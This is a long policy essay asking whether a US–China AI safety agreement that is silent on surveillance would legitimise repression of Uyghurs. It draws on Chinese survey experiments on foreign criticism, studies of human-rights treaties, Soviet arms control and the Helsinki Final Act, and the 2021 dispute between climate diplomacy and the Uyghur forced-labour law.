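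The party publicized more American criticism when relations with Washington were bad. In the 28 days after a clash between the two countries, the newspaper carried about five times as much American criticism as at other times. In the 28 days after a Chinese leader or foreign minister visited the United States, it carried much less. Gruffydd-Jones reports a drop of 166%, which cannot be literal because coverage cannot fall by more than 100%, but the direction is clear. The editors were evidently not just reporting criticism that readers would have heard anyway. When Ilham Tohti, the imprisoned Uyghur scholar whose release 30 organizations requested in September 2026, won a human-rights prize in 2016, few foreign outlets covered it. But the state news agency Xinhua told its readers that the prize was a "blasphemy and mockery of human rights".

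To find out why a censor would do this, Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. He asked about women's rights because research rules in China forbid surveys on more sensitive topics. One group read nothing, a second read two sentences in which an American spokeswoman criticized women's rights in China, and a third read the same words attributed to the African Union. Everyone then said whether women's rights in China were good enough and whether they would sign a petition to improve them.

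The American criticism reduced grievances by about 6.6 percentage points and willingness to sign by about 7.7 points, compared with the group that read nothing. The African Union's criticism had no effect. The American criticism had the largest effect on people with the most national pride, which fits Gruffydd-Jones's explanation that readers took it as an attack on their country and looked for reasons to defend it. The effect disappeared when the spokeswoman added that she blamed the government and not the Chinese people. That result is less certain than the others, because respondents were answering the same question for a second time and may have given it more thought.

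The group that read nothing is the nearest equivalent to diplomatic silence, and it was no more satisfied than the others. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that American silence by itself makes Chinese citizens more content. But it measured reactions minutes after people read a short text, on a subject that people in China may discuss fairly freely. People might respond differently to mass detention or a camera outside their front door.

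A newer experiment, Gruffydd-Jones's *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (2026), tested whether the backlash depends on who chooses to read the criticism. Gruffydd-Jones noted that earlier researchers had shown criticism to everyone, including people who would never have looked at it. He asked Chinese internet users whether they would choose to read a story about hostile American criticism of Beijing's early response to COVID-19, and measured its effect separately on those who would and those who would not. He had expected nationalists to seek the story out, but less nationalist people were more likely to choose it. The story had little effect on those who chose it. Among those who would have avoided it, it raised support for the government and the country but barely changed their view of how Beijing had handled the disease.

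Backlash therefore depends heavily on how the party handles a foreign statement. If censors block it, the few who find it are mostly people it will not antagonize, whereas if state media broadcast it, it reaches the people most likely to rally round the government. Human rights would also still appear in Chinese news if foreign critics kept quiet. Gruffydd-Jones (2025), in *Call Me by Your Name*, shows that the party publicizes racial discrimination in the United States for its own political reasons, and argues that this may make readers more aware of rights that censors normally hide.

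### Whether criticism changes what governments do

Criticism might also work in ways other than through public opinion. Cullen Hendrix and Wendy Wong compared governments' conduct after foreign criticism in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2013) and found that autocracies respond more to it than democracies or mixed regimes do. A foreign report adds little in a democracy, where opposition parties and newspapers already expose abuses, but it may add a great deal in a closed country.

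This is compatible with the Chinese experiments, because officials may free a prisoner to improve relations with other governments even while their citizens resent the foreigners who asked. Gruffydd-Jones thinks concern for foreign relations may have helped free the feminist activists whom China arrested in March 2015. He recommends that neutral countries or organizations lead the criticism and name specific abuses and individual leaders.

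Washington's vague complaint of "misuse" after the 2024 Geneva talks met none of these conditions, and it resembles the criticism that the People's Daily has been most willing to print. A complaint about the IJOP would be harder for the party to use if it named the officials who run the system and, preferably, came from a government that is not China's main rival.

### Human-rights treaties as cover for abuse

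The history of human-rights treaties gives some reason to doubt that adding a sentence on rights to an AI agreement would answer the objection. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied six UN treaties on racial discrimination, civil and political rights, economic and social rights, women, torture and children. Using annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, they scored 153 countries from 1976 to 1999 on a five-step scale of murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. They compared these scores with the number of treaties each country had ratified, controlling for wealth, democracy, population, trade and past repression.

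Countries that had ratified more treaties tended to repress more. The table gives the estimated chance that an average autocracy practised "widespread" repression, the middle level of the scale. At that level, a state imprisons many people for their politics and may often execute or murder opponents. The rows show how many international non-governmental organizations the country's citizens belonged to.

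| Links to international organizations | No treaties | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 36% | 41% | 46% |
| Average | 28% | 33% | 37% | 42% |
| Strong | 24% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe a "paradox of empty promises". Human rights treaties have no serious enforcement, so an abusive government can ratify them at little risk. Ratification then improves its reputation, which makes it harder for others to press for more, and it can use that cover to continue its abuses. Legitimacy in this argument means a reputation abroad that shields a government from pressure. Iraq had ratified five of the six treaties by 1994, when Amnesty described its repression as extreme and directed at the whole population. China had ratified five of the six, including the conventions on torture and racial discrimination, before it opened the camps in Xinjiang.

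Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that governments repressed less where citizens had more links to international organizations. They think activists used human rights treaties to hold governments to their word, as Soviet and East European dissidents did with the Helsinki accords of 1975. This would be difficult in China, where the state tolerates no independent pressure groups.

The claim that ratifying human rights treaties worsens repression has not held up well. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for differences between years, the estimated effect fell by about half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also could not tell whether ratification encouraged abuse or whether some governments ratified while already becoming more violent.

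Christopher Fariss argued in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) that human rights monitors have become stricter, so governments now receive worse scores for conduct that monitors once overlooked. Treaties accumulated over the same years, which would make countries that ratified them look worse than they were. Once he corrected for the stricter standard, ratification was associated with more respect for human rights. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had looked for reporting bias by comparing the length and detail of State Department reports on torture in 15 countries before and after ratification, but that check would not have caught a change in what monitors counted as abuse.

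Fariss's result is an association too, and governments that already intend to improve may be the ones that ratify. It is also an average, so it may not hold for China. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded in *Justice Lost!* (2007) that human-rights law works best in stable or consolidating democracies, and China is neither. A rights clause in an AI agreement might therefore neither harm nor help Uyghurs.

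Hafner-Burton (2005) argues in *Trading Human Rights* that trade agreements influence governments when they have "hard" standards, which tie the economic benefits to compliance, but not when they merely mention rights. An AI agreement could copy this by, for example, denying shared testing tools to any agency that uses them for censorship. But a country that lost its benefits might leave, and if the agreement had been working, its departure would put everyone at risk, a danger trade negotiators don't face when they withdraw a tariff cut.

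### Why the results do not carry over directly to AI

A government accused of torture can cite a human-rights treaty in its defense because the treaty contains promises about rights. An agreement about runaway AI systems or engineered pathogens contains no such promises. Beijing could cite it as proof that China handles AI responsibly, but a diplomat asking about detention in Xinjiang could easily reply that the agreement is irrelevant. A general sentence about respecting human rights in the use of AI would give Beijing something more relevant to cite, as the 2024 UN resolution already does.

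The visit studies apply even less directly to treaties. In Malis and Smith's theory, a visit is informative because the concession depends on one leader staying in power. A treaty binds the state, and Washington would expect Xi's successors to observe it, so signing one reveals less about whether Xi will last. It might reveal more about the party, since a government that negotiates a verification system meant to last decades, like the one in MIRI's draft, presumably expects someone in Beijing to be there to run it. This extends their theory, though, and their data do not test it.

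The Chinese experiments tested reactions to criticism, so they cannot show how people would react to praise or to news of a deal. In a simple experiment, researchers could show some Chinese respondents a report of an AI agreement that omits surveillance, others the same report with a clause on surveillance, and others no report, and then ask all of them about facial recognition by the police. Answers on such a sensitive subject would be hard to trust, and researchers would have to protect the respondents. Without a study like this, nobody can say whether the omission itself adds to the party's support.

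### What the studies support for the recognition claim

The studies support a narrow version of the claim. Public meetings with an American president probably help foreign leaders stay in power, and the ceremonies around a visit can make a leader more popular in the country he visits. An agreement on AI would strengthen Xi in this way if it led to summits that would not otherwise take place, or if the two governments signed it with great ceremony. Trump and Xi had many other reasons to meet in 2026, so the AI talks cannot have added much to what Xi gained from those meetings.

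There is much less support for the idea that silence on surveillance adds to what a government gains from an agreement. Visits helped leaders whom Washington criticized most, American criticism made some Chinese respondents more satisfied, and repressive governments have signed rights treaties without changing their practices. These findings don't show that silence is harmless to Uyghurs, because none of the researchers measured how police behave after a foreign government stops mentioning their victims. But they are evidence against the belief that a general sentence on rights would cancel the recognition a government gets by signing.

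A government worried about conferring recognition would do better to keep the signing modest. Officials could sign the text without the presidents, just as experts met in Geneva in 2024 without them. Criticism of surveillance could come separately, with names and evidence, from countries that Chinese readers do not regard as rivals.

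## Arms control and human rights with the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union was a one-party state that imprisoned its critics and dominated Eastern Europe, but American presidents signed nuclear treaties with it that contain nothing about repression. Safety advocates who compare an AI agreement to arms control rely on those treaties. During the same years, however, the United States made trade depend on human rights and signed a broad European agreement that included them, so the Soviet case also offers evidence about alternatives to silence.

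### The missile treaties and the Senate

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. If one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would have a reason to build more. The preamble, which appears in Russian Life's *1972 ABM Treaty* (2012), presents the limits as a way to curb the arms race. The treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and the two governments later cut this to one site. The articles cover interceptors, radars and verification, and none concerns how either government treats its citizens.

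Supporters in the Senate defended the treaty on military grounds. Edmund Muskie, a Democrat, called it potentially the most important arms control measure in recent years, according to the Congressional Record. Another speaker warned against expecting too much from a first step and wanted the United States to keep its position of strength. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty unanimously, and the full Senate approved it 88 to 2 on 3 August 1972, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*.

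Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. Within three years, both countries had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 300 to 3,400 miles, 867 American and 1,752 Soviet (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Approves Major Arms Treaty in Time for Opening of Moscow Summit*, 1988). It was the first arms treaty under which the superpowers inspected each other's sites. Like the ABM Treaty, it is a silent agreement. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586*).

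The five opponents were conservatives, and their best-known complaints had little to do with Soviet citizens. Jesse Helms argued that Gorbachev, as a party official, had no authority to sign for the Soviet state. Malcolm Wallop wanted any Soviet violation to be grounds for American withdrawal. Steve Symms tried to postpone the treaty until the president certified that Moscow was complying with an earlier arms agreement, but lost 89 to 8 (Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 570*). The longest dispute was over whether a president could reinterpret a treaty after the Senate had approved it. In support of the treaty, the Foreign Relations Committee warned that rejection could cripple the alliance with Western Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

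Human rights came up twice in the final hours. On Thursday night senators passed by voice vote an amendment urging the president to stress the link between human rights and lasting peace at every opportunity. JTA's *Reagan Stresses Human Rights in Pre-Summit Helsinki Speech* explains that Moscow did not have to agree to the amendment because it left the treaty unchanged. Two American organizations that campaigned for Soviet Jews welcomed it. On Friday Larry Pressler, a Republican, proposed requiring Reagan to certify at the coming summit whether Moscow was meeting its human-rights obligations. His proposal failed, 86 to 10.

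Senators therefore accepted the weak form of the objection and rejected anything that might embarrass the president or delay the treaty. Several of the ten who sided with Pressler must have voted for the treaty, since only five senators opposed it. In this case, concern about repression changed what the Senate said about the treaty but did not put its approval at risk.

### Reagan's parallel track

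Reagan called his approach to Moscow "comprehensive" and divided it into a "four-part agenda". Briefing papers in the Reagan Library's *Moscow Summit* (1988) cover arms control, human rights, regional conflicts such as Afghanistan, and exchanges between the two countries. The human rights papers have separate headings for religious rights, prisoners of conscience and freedom of movement. In an oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a participant lists three tasks in the months before the summit: getting the INF Treaty through the Senate, trying to finish a treaty on long-range missiles, and advancing Reagan's human rights agenda.

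On the day the Senate voted, Reagan was in Helsinki on his way to Moscow. In a speech there, JTA reported, he argued that governments could achieve neither lasting security nor human rights unless they pursued both. Although he linked the two goals in the speech, he had already signed the treaty and attached no human rights condition to it. He asked why Soviet authorities still divided families, blocked marriages and set quotas on emigration, and he called for laws to protect speech and worship.

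Reagan also planned to meet dissidents and "refuseniks", Jews whom the Soviet authorities had refused permission to emigrate, at the American embassy in Moscow. The deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Petrovsky, complained that such a meeting was "hardly aimed at improving mutual understanding", and two refuseniks from Leningrad were warned not to attend. Reagan held the meeting and publicly criticized Soviet repression in detail while in Moscow, and Gorbachev still completed the nuclear weapons treaty with him that week.

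But Gorbachev was already changing his country, and Reagan welcomed the improvements in the same speech. Because Gorbachev wanted reform, he had less to lose from hearing about prisoners than Xi would. It is also hard to tell how much Reagan's pressure added to what Gorbachev would have done anyway.

In June 1975, by contrast, President Gerald Ford declined the main American trade union federation's invitation to a banquet for Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the novelist whom Moscow had expelled for writing about Soviet prison camps. Snyder's *Jerry, Don't Go* reports that the State Department advised Ford to decline and that the National Security Council feared a meeting could insult the Soviet Union. Ford's press secretary said that the president had a crowded week, but reporters pointed out that he had found time for the footballer Pelé.

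Officials held back a gesture of support for a victim of repression to protect relations with the government responsible, which is better evidence for the displacement claim than anything in the AI talks of 2026. It does not show that arms control forces governments to do this, and some of Ford's staff disagreed with the advice. One of them, Max Friedersdorf, wrote that if détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, could not stand a meeting with Solzhenitsyn, it would "fall on some other account". Reagan, then a former governor of California, attacked the refusal in his newspaper column, and as president he met the refuseniks. How much a silent treaty displaces human rights seems to depend heavily on who holds office.

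### Making trade depend on emigration

Congress also used linkage, but attached it to trade. In August 1972, the month the Senate approved the ABM Treaty, Moscow began charging would-be emigrants very large fees, supposedly to repay the cost of their education. The fees mainly targeted Jews hoping to leave for Israel and the West, according to the Carnegie Council. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik, both Democrats, responded with an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, which Ford signed in January 1975. The amendment denied normal tariff treatment to communist countries that restricted emigration, though a president could grant a waiver year by year if a country's emigration policy improved.

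A treaty that was silent on Soviet repression had not stopped Congress from acting against it. But Moscow, which had hoped for as much as $40 billion in American credits, responded by repudiating its 1972 trade agreement with Washington, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*.

Counts of Jewish emigration vary, and the table combines several. Most of the figures up to 1973 come from JTA's *Laws to Reduce Soviet Bars to Emigration Under Attack*. The figures for 1974 and 1975 come from a government table in the Reagan Library, those for 1977 to 1980 from JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, and the last two from the encyclopedia.

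| Year | Jews leaving the Soviet Union | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–70 | 8,975 in ten years | |
| 1971 | 12,877 | International campaign for emigration begins |
| 1972 | 31,903 | ABM Treaty; emigration fees |
| 1973 | 34,933 | Jackson and Vanik press for their law |
| 1974 | 20,200 | |
| 1975 | 13,209 | Amendment becomes law in January; Helsinki Final Act in August |
| 1977 | 16,736 | |
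| 1978 | Nearly 29,000 | |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Arms treaty signed in June; invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | Under 22,000 | |
| 1990 | 213,042 | Gorbachev seeks American trade |
| 1991 | 179,720 | |

Emigration from the Soviet Union fell by more than 60% between 1973 and 1975. Critics of linkage can cite this as proof that it backfired, but the decline began in 1974, before the Jackson-Vanik amendment became law. The Soviet government may have been reacting to the pending bill, or relations may have been worsening for other reasons.

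The earlier rise in emigration suggests that the threat of a law achieved more than the law did. According to JTA, Soviet officials let more people go from 1971 onwards to prove that no American law was necessary. That reason disappeared once Congress passed the law. Moscow could still hope for a waiver, and according to the encyclopedia, emigration rose whenever Soviet leaders wanted trade, in 1978 and 1979 and again under Gorbachev. Supporters credited the amendment with the release of many tens of thousands of Jews. However, other things changed in the same years, including the progress of arms control talks, and by 1990 Gorbachev was opening the country more generally.

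Supporters had two advantages that supporters of a surveillance clause in an AI agreement would lack: emigration is easy to count, and Moscow could grant it without dismantling its police. Some campaigners understood this. JTA's *Congress Drops McClure Amendment, Easing Fears of Soviet Jewry Groups* reports that when Senator James McClure proposed a broader human-rights test in the late 1980s, Micah Naftalin of the Union of Councils for Soviet Jews worried that it would set an "unmeetable" standard and weaken the existing law. The president of the Jewish organization B'nai B'rith International called the proposal a "wholly unrealistic demand".

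Linking human rights to trade was also safer than linking them to arms control. When Moscow pulled out of the trade agreement, American exporters lost business and would-be emigrants may have lost their chance to leave, but the nuclear limits stayed in place. Advocates of linkage with China could make access to American chips or markets conditional on the release of prisoners and leave the AI agreement out of it. If this failed, the prisoners would be among those harmed, as Soviet Jews probably were in 1975.

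### The legitimation objection at Helsinki

The Helsinki Final Act is the closest historical precedent for the legitimation objection, which critics raised even though the text included human rights. Thirty-five European and North American countries signed it on 1 August 1975 after three years of negotiation. It covers borders, military confidence-building, trade and human contacts. Its ten principles include respect for existing frontiers, non-intervention in other states' internal affairs and respect for human rights (Principle VII).

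Moscow mostly wanted the other governments to accept the borders and political order that the Red Army had established in Eastern Europe. Soviet negotiators resisted the human-rights language but eventually accepted it as a necessary concession, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*. They had some reason to think it would constrain them little, since Stalin had agreed to high-minded promises about liberated Europe at Yalta in 1945 and ignored them.

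American critics also saw the Helsinki agreement as accepting Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Reagan said that Ford's trip to Helsinki put "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations". Solzhenitsyn called the agreement a "betrayal of Eastern Europe". George Ball, a former under secretary of state, objected to drinking toasts to the division of the continent. The Wall Street Journal told Ford to stay at home because the conference was a symbol of "Soviet hegemony in Eastern Europe" (quoted in American Diplomacy's *Helsinki and Human Rights*, 2014). Leaders of Polish, Baltic, Ukrainian and other émigré groups wrote to the White House, where a sample of letters had 558 against the agreement and 32 in favour.

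This was the recognition claim, and many more people made it then than have made it about AI. The critics included the exiles and ethnic communities most directly concerned, whereas few Uyghur or Tibetan organizations have yet made the claim about the AI talks. Ford tried to answer the critics by inviting sixteen ethnic leaders to the White House and telling them that the United States still did not recognize the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Then, on the day he left, he dropped a sentence saying the same thing from his departure speech. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had been furious about the sentence because he thought it would insult Moscow. Journalists already had the original text, and the omission revived the dispute.

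The Act was a political statement and needed no vote in Congress, so the objection could not block it. Snyder thinks the controversy helped Reagan's challenge to Ford for the Republican nomination and contributed to Ford's defeat in the 1976 election. The objection can therefore hurt a president politically even when an agreement is not put to a vote in the legislature.

Many historians think the critics misread the text. The Act allows states to change borders peacefully, and Moscow had already secured much of what it wanted in treaties with West Germany. Richard Davy writes that commentators "wrongly claim" that the Act endorsed Soviet rule. Both sides could still use the Act as they liked. *How the Helsinki Final Act changed my life*, a memoir in Eurozine, says that a Czechoslovak newspaper celebrated a great victory for Soviet diplomacy. When Western diplomats complained about Soviet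 abuses, the Kremlin replied that the section on principles protected its internal affairs, according to an EBSCO reference article. Beijing could use the word "respect" in the September 2026 formula the same way.

### What dissidents did with the text

Communist governments published the Final Act at home, according to the Center for History and New Media, and Soviet newspapers printed all of it, including the humanitarian provisions. Citizens could now cite commitments their own governments had signed. On 12 May 1976 eleven people in Moscow, among them the activists Anatoly Shcharansky and Vitaly Rubin, founded what became known as the Moscow Helsinki Group to monitor whether the Soviet government was complying with the Act. In January 1977 Czechoslovak citizens published Charter 77, which asked their government to honour the human-rights provisions it had accepted. More than a thousand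 people eventually signed it.

The Helsinki Final Act had this effect partly because dissidents who gathered evidence had someone abroad to send it to. The Act provided for later meetings to review how countries were carrying it out, and in 1976 the US Congress set up a commission, over Kissinger's resistance, to collect information on abuses. Finch, in a University of Maryland thesis, traces how American journalists in Moscow had already befriended dissidents and publicized their cases, which led politicians to take them up.

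Snyder argues that this network shaped the reforms of the late 1980s and helped end the division of Europe. Robert Gates, who worked on Ford's National Security Council and later ran the CIA, wrote that the conference "provided the spark that kindled widespread resistance" to communist authority. Michael Cotey Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018) traces the start of communism's collapse to Helsinki, according to Vladislav Zubok's introduction to a roundtable on the book, reposted on the blog Diplomatizzando.

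Others doubt that the effect was so large. The historian Péter Bencsik (2025) points out that most Warsaw Pact countries kept restricting their citizens' travel despite what they had signed, and that governments found the new protests "relatively easy to suppress". The Soviet authorities arrested most of the Moscow group's leading members, including Shcharansky, and those still free disbanded it in 1982. Edward Lucas, a commentator at the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks queues, shortages, petty officials and resentment of Russian rule destroyed the regimes' legitimacy, together with outside pressure from Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. He accuses Western liberals of exaggerating Helsinki's importance to avoid giving conservatives credit.

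The timeline is consistent with both views. Communist rule lasted fourteen years after the Helsinki Final Act in Eastern Europe and sixteen in the Soviet Union, long enough for debt, the war in Afghanistan and Gorbachev's choices to matter more than the Act. But dissidents in several countries organized around it soon after it was signed, and some of them were running governments by 1990. The Act probably gave an existing opposition a common language and a foreign audience, and its effect on the collapse itself was smaller and hard to separate from other causes.

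Bencsik says that suppression was easy "at least" in states without heavy debts, which implies that governments in need of Western loans had to be more careful. China is a creditor, so it lacks that reason for caution. It also has a stricter censorship system than the Soviet Union ever did, and it has already punished an effort like Charter 77. In 2008 several hundred Chinese intellectuals and activists signed Charter 08, which Charter 77 had inspired, and a court later sentenced Liu Xiaobo, who helped write it, to eleven years in prison.

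A sentence on surveillance in an AI agreement could still be useful outside China, to exiles and foreign legislators, if the agreement also required governments to discuss it at regular meetings. Without such meetings, it would resemble the rights language that China co-sponsored at the United Nations in 2024, which includes no monitoring.

### Why the Senate never voted on SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on the treaty, and the debate never resumed.

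Soviet repression probably played only a small part in the failure of SALT II, though nobody can measure it exactly because the full Senate never voted on the treaty. Before the invasion of Afghanistan, opponents had mainly attacked the treaty's military terms and the difficulty of checking Soviet compliance. Carter had signed it less than a year after a Soviet court sent Shcharansky to prison, so he was evidently not making arms control depend on the treatment of dissidents. Jewish emigration also reached a record high in 1979, which weakened the complaint about emigration that had united Congress five years before. The invasion ended the treaty's chances of ratification. Distrust of the Soviet government, which its treatment of dissidents had certainly deepened, may have made senators readier to give up on the treaty.

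The failure to ratify SALT II also mattered less than one might expect. Reagan called the treaty "fatally flawed" but kept to it until 1986, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported, and the House repeatedly voted to hold him to its limits on launchers. Two governments can observe an agreement for years without ratification if it suits both. An AI agreement might work the same way, which would leave objectors in the legislature with less power than the two-thirds rule suggests.

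### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The objectors' best answer is that AI, unlike warheads, is an instrument of domestic repression. The missiles that Moscow destroyed under the INF Treaty had never helped the KGB, the Soviet security police, open letters or find dissidents. Nuclear weapons did protect Soviet rule in Eastern Europe by deterring foreign armies, as Ball conceded when he accepted that the West should not start a world war over Prague, where Soviet tanks had crushed a reform movement in 1968. But neither missile treaty made the police in Prague or Moscow more effective.

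Omitting surveillance from an AI agreement therefore differs from omitting prison camps from a missile treaty, because police surveillance is a use of the technology being regulated. If an agreement restricts some dangerous uses of AI but does not mention its use by the police, people in Xinjiang could reasonably ask why.

The difference matters most for the assistance and definition claims. American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, while a Soviet team did the same in Utah, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. What the inspectors learned about missile production was useless for catching dissidents. American methods for testing and steering AI models might help a censor, and chips certainly could. No one could have used the INF Treaty to spread a meaning of "safety" that excluded the KGB, because the word was not also a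 term in Soviet policing, as "AI safety" already is in China.

The recognition and displacement claims apply in much the same way whatever the subject of the agreement. A summit on missiles gives a leader as much standing as a summit on AI, and an official who fears upsetting a negotiating partner will drop a critical speech in either case. The Soviet record therefore remains good evidence on both claims, though it is mixed. Ford avoided Solzhenitsyn, while Reagan invited refuseniks to the embassy.

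Safety advocates can reply that "AI" covers very different systems. The cameras and databases in Xinjiang are not the models that might escape human control, and a treaty on training the largest models could be nearly as remote from everyday policing as a missile treaty was. This is a good defense of an incident hotline but a weaker one of MIRI's draft treaty, which would regulate chips that police can also use. It will become weaker still if police forces start to depend on the most capable models.

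The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 may be a closer precedent than either missile treaty. It bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. The negotiators deliberately left this exception in place, although police do use tear gas against protesters. Supporters of a narrow AI agreement can cite the convention as proof that states can restrict a technology in war without agreeing to limit its use at home, while objectors can answer that such a bargain leaves the police free to carry on.

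Reagan did not have to consider whether destroying missiles would equip the KGB. American officials negotiating with China over chips or testing methods will have to consider whether an agreement would equip its Ministry of Public Security. They will also have to specify, in the agreement or in US export rules, what Chinese police may not receive.

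## Climate cooperation with China and the Uyghur forced-labour law, 2021

In 2021 the United States wanted China's help against climate change while Congress was trying to punish China for its treatment of Uyghurs. The resulting dispute is the closest parallel so far to the one over AI. John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, told a House committee in May that China produced nearly 30% of the world's emissions and so had to be part of the solution. In November he and his Chinese counterpart announced a joint declaration that does not mention Xinjiang. Over the same months a bill to ban imports made with Uyghur forced labour stalled in the House, and several of its supporters blamed the climate talks.

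### Solar panels and forced labour

American climate policy depended on Xinjiang. Most solar panels are made from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Nearly half of the world's polysilicon came from Xinjiang in 2020, according to The Dispatch's *How the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Became Law* (2022), and prices were soaring the next year. Chinese factories also made 72% of the world's solar panels in 2019, Kerry told the committee. A government that wanted a lot of cheap panels quickly had a reason to avoid restricting imports from Xinjiang, even if it did not care what Beijing thought.

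The bill, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, presumes that anything produced wholly or partly in Xinjiang involved forced labour. Customs officers can block such goods unless the importer provides "clear and convincing evidence" to the contrary. The rule also covers solar panels that factories elsewhere assemble from Xinjiang silicon.

In June 2021 the administration banned imports from Hoshine Silicon, a Chinese supplier to the solar industry with links to forced labour. Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin reported a "fierce debate" among officials over the decision, because some feared it would disrupt the solar industry. The administration was therefore willing to act against a solar company during the climate talks, but banning imports from a whole region was a much bigger step.

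### The letter of July 2021 and the replies

On 7 July, 48 progressive and environmental groups wrote to Biden and Congress, asking them to "eschew the dominant antagonistic approach" to China and put cooperation on climate first. The signatories included the Sunrise Movement, 350 Action, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Friends of the Earth (2021), which published the letter. The groups argued that hostile talk about China damaged the relationships that climate action needed, fuelled violence against Asian Americans and made it easier to increase military spending. They added that the United States had produced a quarter of all emissions since the Industrial Revolution, twice China's share, and so had a duty to do more than China.

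The letter does not mention Xinjiang or Uyghurs. It refers to human rights once, in a list of standards for the two countries to promote together. It also praises China's industrial capacity in clean energy without acknowledging that some of that capacity relied on forced labour. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua quickly publicized the letter in *Progressive groups call on US gov't to better cooperate with China* (2021).

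In Foreign Policy's *COP26 Is Silent on Human Rights in China* (2021), Omer Kanat, director of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, said his organization felt the groups were "sacrificing Uyghurs to convince China to come to the table". His colleague Greve feared in *Human rights must not be forgotten amid China's empty climate change promises* (2021) that Beijing would succeed in creating a trade-off between climate goals and human rights. Some environmentalists objected too. The Breakthrough Institute's *Courting Beijing in the Name of Climate is Misguided* rejected the idea that climate action required Washington to repair relations with Beijing.

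Kanat and Greve were making the displacement claim. They feared that Americans would stop pressing Beijing in order to get a climate agreement, and neither argued that an agreement would make China look respectable. The groups had not proposed this bargain, but they had asked for less confrontation without making an exception for Xinjiang, so Uyghurs could reasonably conclude that pressure over their treatment was to be toned down too. The groups could have answered much of this criticism with a sentence supporting the forced-labour bill. Safety advocates who ask Washington to cooperate with Beijing on AI could learn from their failure to include one.

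### Kerry's answers

On 27 January, a week after Biden took office, Kerry promised that Washington's differences with China would "never be traded for anything that has to do with climate" (Ward 2021, *Kerry Promises US Climate Change Diplomacy Won’t Weaken China Policy*). He gave intellectual property theft and the South China Sea as examples.

At the House hearing on 12 May, Michael McCaul, the committee's senior Republican, asked how Kerry would keep slave labour out of the climate solution. Kerry agreed that forced labour in solar panels was a problem, said the administration was considering sanctions and repeated that "nothing can be traded". Another Republican, Chris Smith, asked whether Kerry had raised the treatment of Uyghurs on his recent trip to China. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, Kerry replied that he had raised it with senior officials but not with Xie Zhenhua,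 the Chinese climate envoy, who had no say over it. He said that deciding how to respond to the abuses was "not my lane" and was up to Congress or the administration.

Kerry was criticised for the phrase for months. In a letter to Biden that September, Rubio and Smith (2021) wrote that he had given it as his reason for not discussing slave labour with Xie. The transcript does not support this, because he was talking about who should decide the American response. Parallel tracks normally divide the work this way. The arrangement fails if the climate negotiator's needs start to shape what other officials do about human rights.

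Beijing tried to make climate cooperation conditional on US concessions elsewhere. When Kerry held talks in Tianjin in early September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him that climate cooperation "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations". Chinese officials pressed Washington to lift its sanctions on solar companies in return for greater cooperation, according to Dou (2021) in the Washington Post. Kerry answered that climate was not "a geostrategic weapon or tool" and that he could only pass the complaints on to Biden and the secretary of state, according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat, *Advocates fear US weighing climate vs. human rights on China* (2021).

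Later that month, David Westin of Bloomberg asked Kerry how one trades off climate against human rights. Kerry, who had denied in January that there would be any such trade, replied that life was "always full of tough choices", according to the Washington Examiner's *John Kerry says we have ‘tough choices’ between climate change and … genocide*. He may only have meant that diplomacy is difficult, but he did not dispute the premise that the two had to be traded off.

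Kerry liked to point out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated with the "Evil Empire", but Reagan also publicly criticised Soviet repression. An envoy with one subject can't be expected to both negotiate and criticise, so someone more senior has to do the criticising. Human-rights advocates noticed that the White House summary of Biden's call with Xi on 9 September did not mention human rights.

### Whether officials tried to slow the Act

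The Senate passed its version of the bill without opposition on 14 July. The House took almost five months to vote, although it had passed a similar bill the year before.

The best evidence that officials worked against the bill comes from Senator Jeff Merkley, who sponsored it with the Republican Marco Rubio. As a Democrat with a long record on climate policy, Merkley had little reason to invent the story. He told The Dispatch that he heard more concerns from the administration as the bill came closer to passing, and that some officials "really felt like this bill would be damaging for our efforts on climate". Rogin reported that in October the deputy secretary of state, Wendy Sherman, told Merkley that the administration wanted a more "targeted and deliberative approach". That would have undercut the bill, which worked by covering the whole region. Kerry's deputy, Jonathan Pershing, reportedly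 told members of Congress that moving solar supply chains out of Xinjiang would take about five to ten years and asked for flexibility in the meantime.

Officials denied lobbying on the bill. White House press secretary Jen Psaki said the administration had offered "technical assistance", and a senior State Department official said the department was "not opposing" the bill, according to Axios' *Congress calls on Biden to impose "first real costs" over China's genocide* (2021). The White House would not say whether Biden would sign it.

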